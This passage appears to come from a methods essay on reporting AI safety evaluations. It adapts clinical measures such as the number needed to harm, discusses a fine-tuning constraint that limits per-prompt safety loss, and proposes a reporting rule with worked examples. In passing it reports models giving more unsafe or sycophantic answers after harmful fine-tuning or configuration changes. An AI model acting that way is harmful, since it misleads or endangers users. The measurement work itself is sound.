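where p₀ is the share of patients who respond to the standard treatment and p₁ the share who respond to the new one. Since 1/p is the average number of patients a doctor treats per response, the RNT is the number of patients saved per response. If the response rate goes from 10% to 20%, it falls from 10 patients to 5, so the RNT is 5. If the rate goes from 40% to 50%, the RNT is 0.5. The NNT is 10 in both cases.

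When the rates are equal, the RNT is zero and its interval is an ordinary range. In two lung cancer trials that added further chemotherapy, the NNTs were 21.4 and 22.7, and both intervals ran through infinity. The RNTs were 0.28 (−0.29 to 0.86) and 0.61 (−1.11 to 2.33). The difference between them reflects the lower response rates in the second trial.

The RNT suits benchmarks less well because safe rates are usually high, which makes it very small. The paper acknowledges this and suggests counting per 100 responses. On that scale, a model needs about 132 items to give 100 safe answers in direct calls and 146 under map-reduce, a difference of 14. The NNH is also 14, but only by coincidence, and this would confuse anyone who saw both.

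Using unsafe answers as the event gives larger numbers but makes the measure unstable again. Qwen3-30B gives one unsafe response per 79 requests with 8 experts and one per 39 with 4 experts, a difference of 39. If the 8-expert baseline had produced five unsafe responses instead of six, the difference would have been 55. The RNT is stable when the two rates are close, but not when they are near zero, which is where developers want the rate of unsafe answers to be. Reporting both rates conveys the same information without this instability.

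### Limiting how many prompts get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address the cancelling of gains and losses. They study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data, often with some loss of safety. Their method takes a set of prompts with known safe responses and measures how much less likely the fine-tuned model is to produce each one:

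Δᵢ = log(original model's probability of safe response i) − log(fine-tuned model's probability of it).

The usual approach limits the average of Δ. Theirs limits the share of prompts for which Δ exceeds a threshold τ:

(number of prompts with Δᵢ > τ) / n ≤ α.

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the target is that at most 5% of the safe responses lose more than about a tenth of their original probability.

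The average isn't enough on its own. Suppose that 10 prompts in 100 worsen by 0.4 and the rest don't change. The average worsening is 0.04, which is within a limit of 0.05, but twice the permitted share of prompts is over the threshold. Large improvements on other prompts could lower the average further, even though those ten would be no better.

The method seems to work for training. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up half of the data. Before fine-tuning, the model responded harmfully to 35.0% of 700 test prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised that to 54.6%, an NNH of 5, while their method left it at 34.0%. On school mathematics, their method led to lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (26.7% compared with 63.3%).

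They offer this as a training constraint, but evaluators could adapt it for reporting. When answers are scored only as safe or unsafe, an item can get worse only by flipping from safe to unsafe, so the limit becomes b/n ≤ α. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce flipped 330 of 2,473 answers (13.3%) to unsafe. It would fail a 5% limit even though its safe rate rose slightly.

A limit on b/n also has a weakness, because b includes flips that happen by chance. Using the model's probabilities, as Entesari and Fazlyab do, reduces this problem, but it requires access to them and depends on one chosen safe response per prompt. A model that has learned to refuse in different words would therefore appear to have become less safe.

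### A reporting rule

For each comparison, an evaluator should report the following, in this order:

1. The drop, with a 95% interval calculated from the paired results. The drop exists for every result, and other researchers can average it.
2. The safe rate in both conditions, with the model, the benchmark, the number of items and the scoring rule, including what happens to unreadable answers. Any of these can change the result or its meaning.
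3. Both flip counts, because a small drop can conceal many changed answers.
4. The NNH, only if the interval for the drop excludes zero, with its own interval and the word "harm" or "benefit". Otherwise its interval passes through infinity, and few readers will interpret that correctly.

The fourth item is optional, since most readers will find extra unsafe answers per 1,000 more useful. Medical guidelines support reporting the first two. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, CONSORT, the standard for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving relative and absolute measures together. Readers can work out the relative risk from the two safe rates.

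Omitting the NNH when a result is uncertain makes the published NNHs overstate small harms on average, but this is acceptable as long as the drop in safety is always reported. *Strengths and pitfalls* takes a similar approach. It moves numbers needed to treat for overall survival to a supplement when the trial found no significant survival benefit, and it doesn't count a number as evidence of benefit if its interval includes infinity.

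A large drop could read:

> Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.7% of Qwen3-30B's responses to 472 harmful requests as safe with 8 active experts and 68.4% with 2, a fall of 30.3 pp (95% interval 26.0 to 34.6). With 2 experts, 147 responses became unsafe and 4 became safe. The NNH was 3.3 (2.9 to 3.8).

Here the evaluator needs to name the judge. Harmful responses rose by only 1.48 percentage points when judged with the HarmBench classifier, so the evaluator should give that result in the next sentence.

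A small, uncertain drop gets no NNH:

With 4 active experts instead of 8, Qwen3-30B's safe rate on the same requests, under the same judge, fell from 98.73% to 97.46%. Eight responses became unsafe and two became safe. The drop was 1.27 percentage points (95% interval from a gain of 0.04 to a drop of 2.58), so the test does not establish whether safety changed.

The interval keeps this from sounding like an all-clear, because it allows for as many as 26 more unsafe responses per 1,000.

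For a gain, the baseline can be ordinary map-reduce and the change Gringras's version with the answer options restored:

> Showing every worker the answer options raised Claude Opus 4.6's safe rate under map-reduce from 78.5% to 93.0%, an increase of 14.5 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 20.0). The number needed to benefit was 7 (5 to 11). The test used 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ items scored against an answer key, with unreadable answers counted as unsafe. With the options shown, 31 answers became safe and 2 became unsafe.

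Gringras doesn't report those two flip counts, so readers have to work them out from the net gain of 29 answers and the smallest p-value given for this experiment, 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. With that gain, this p-value requires a split of 31 to 2.
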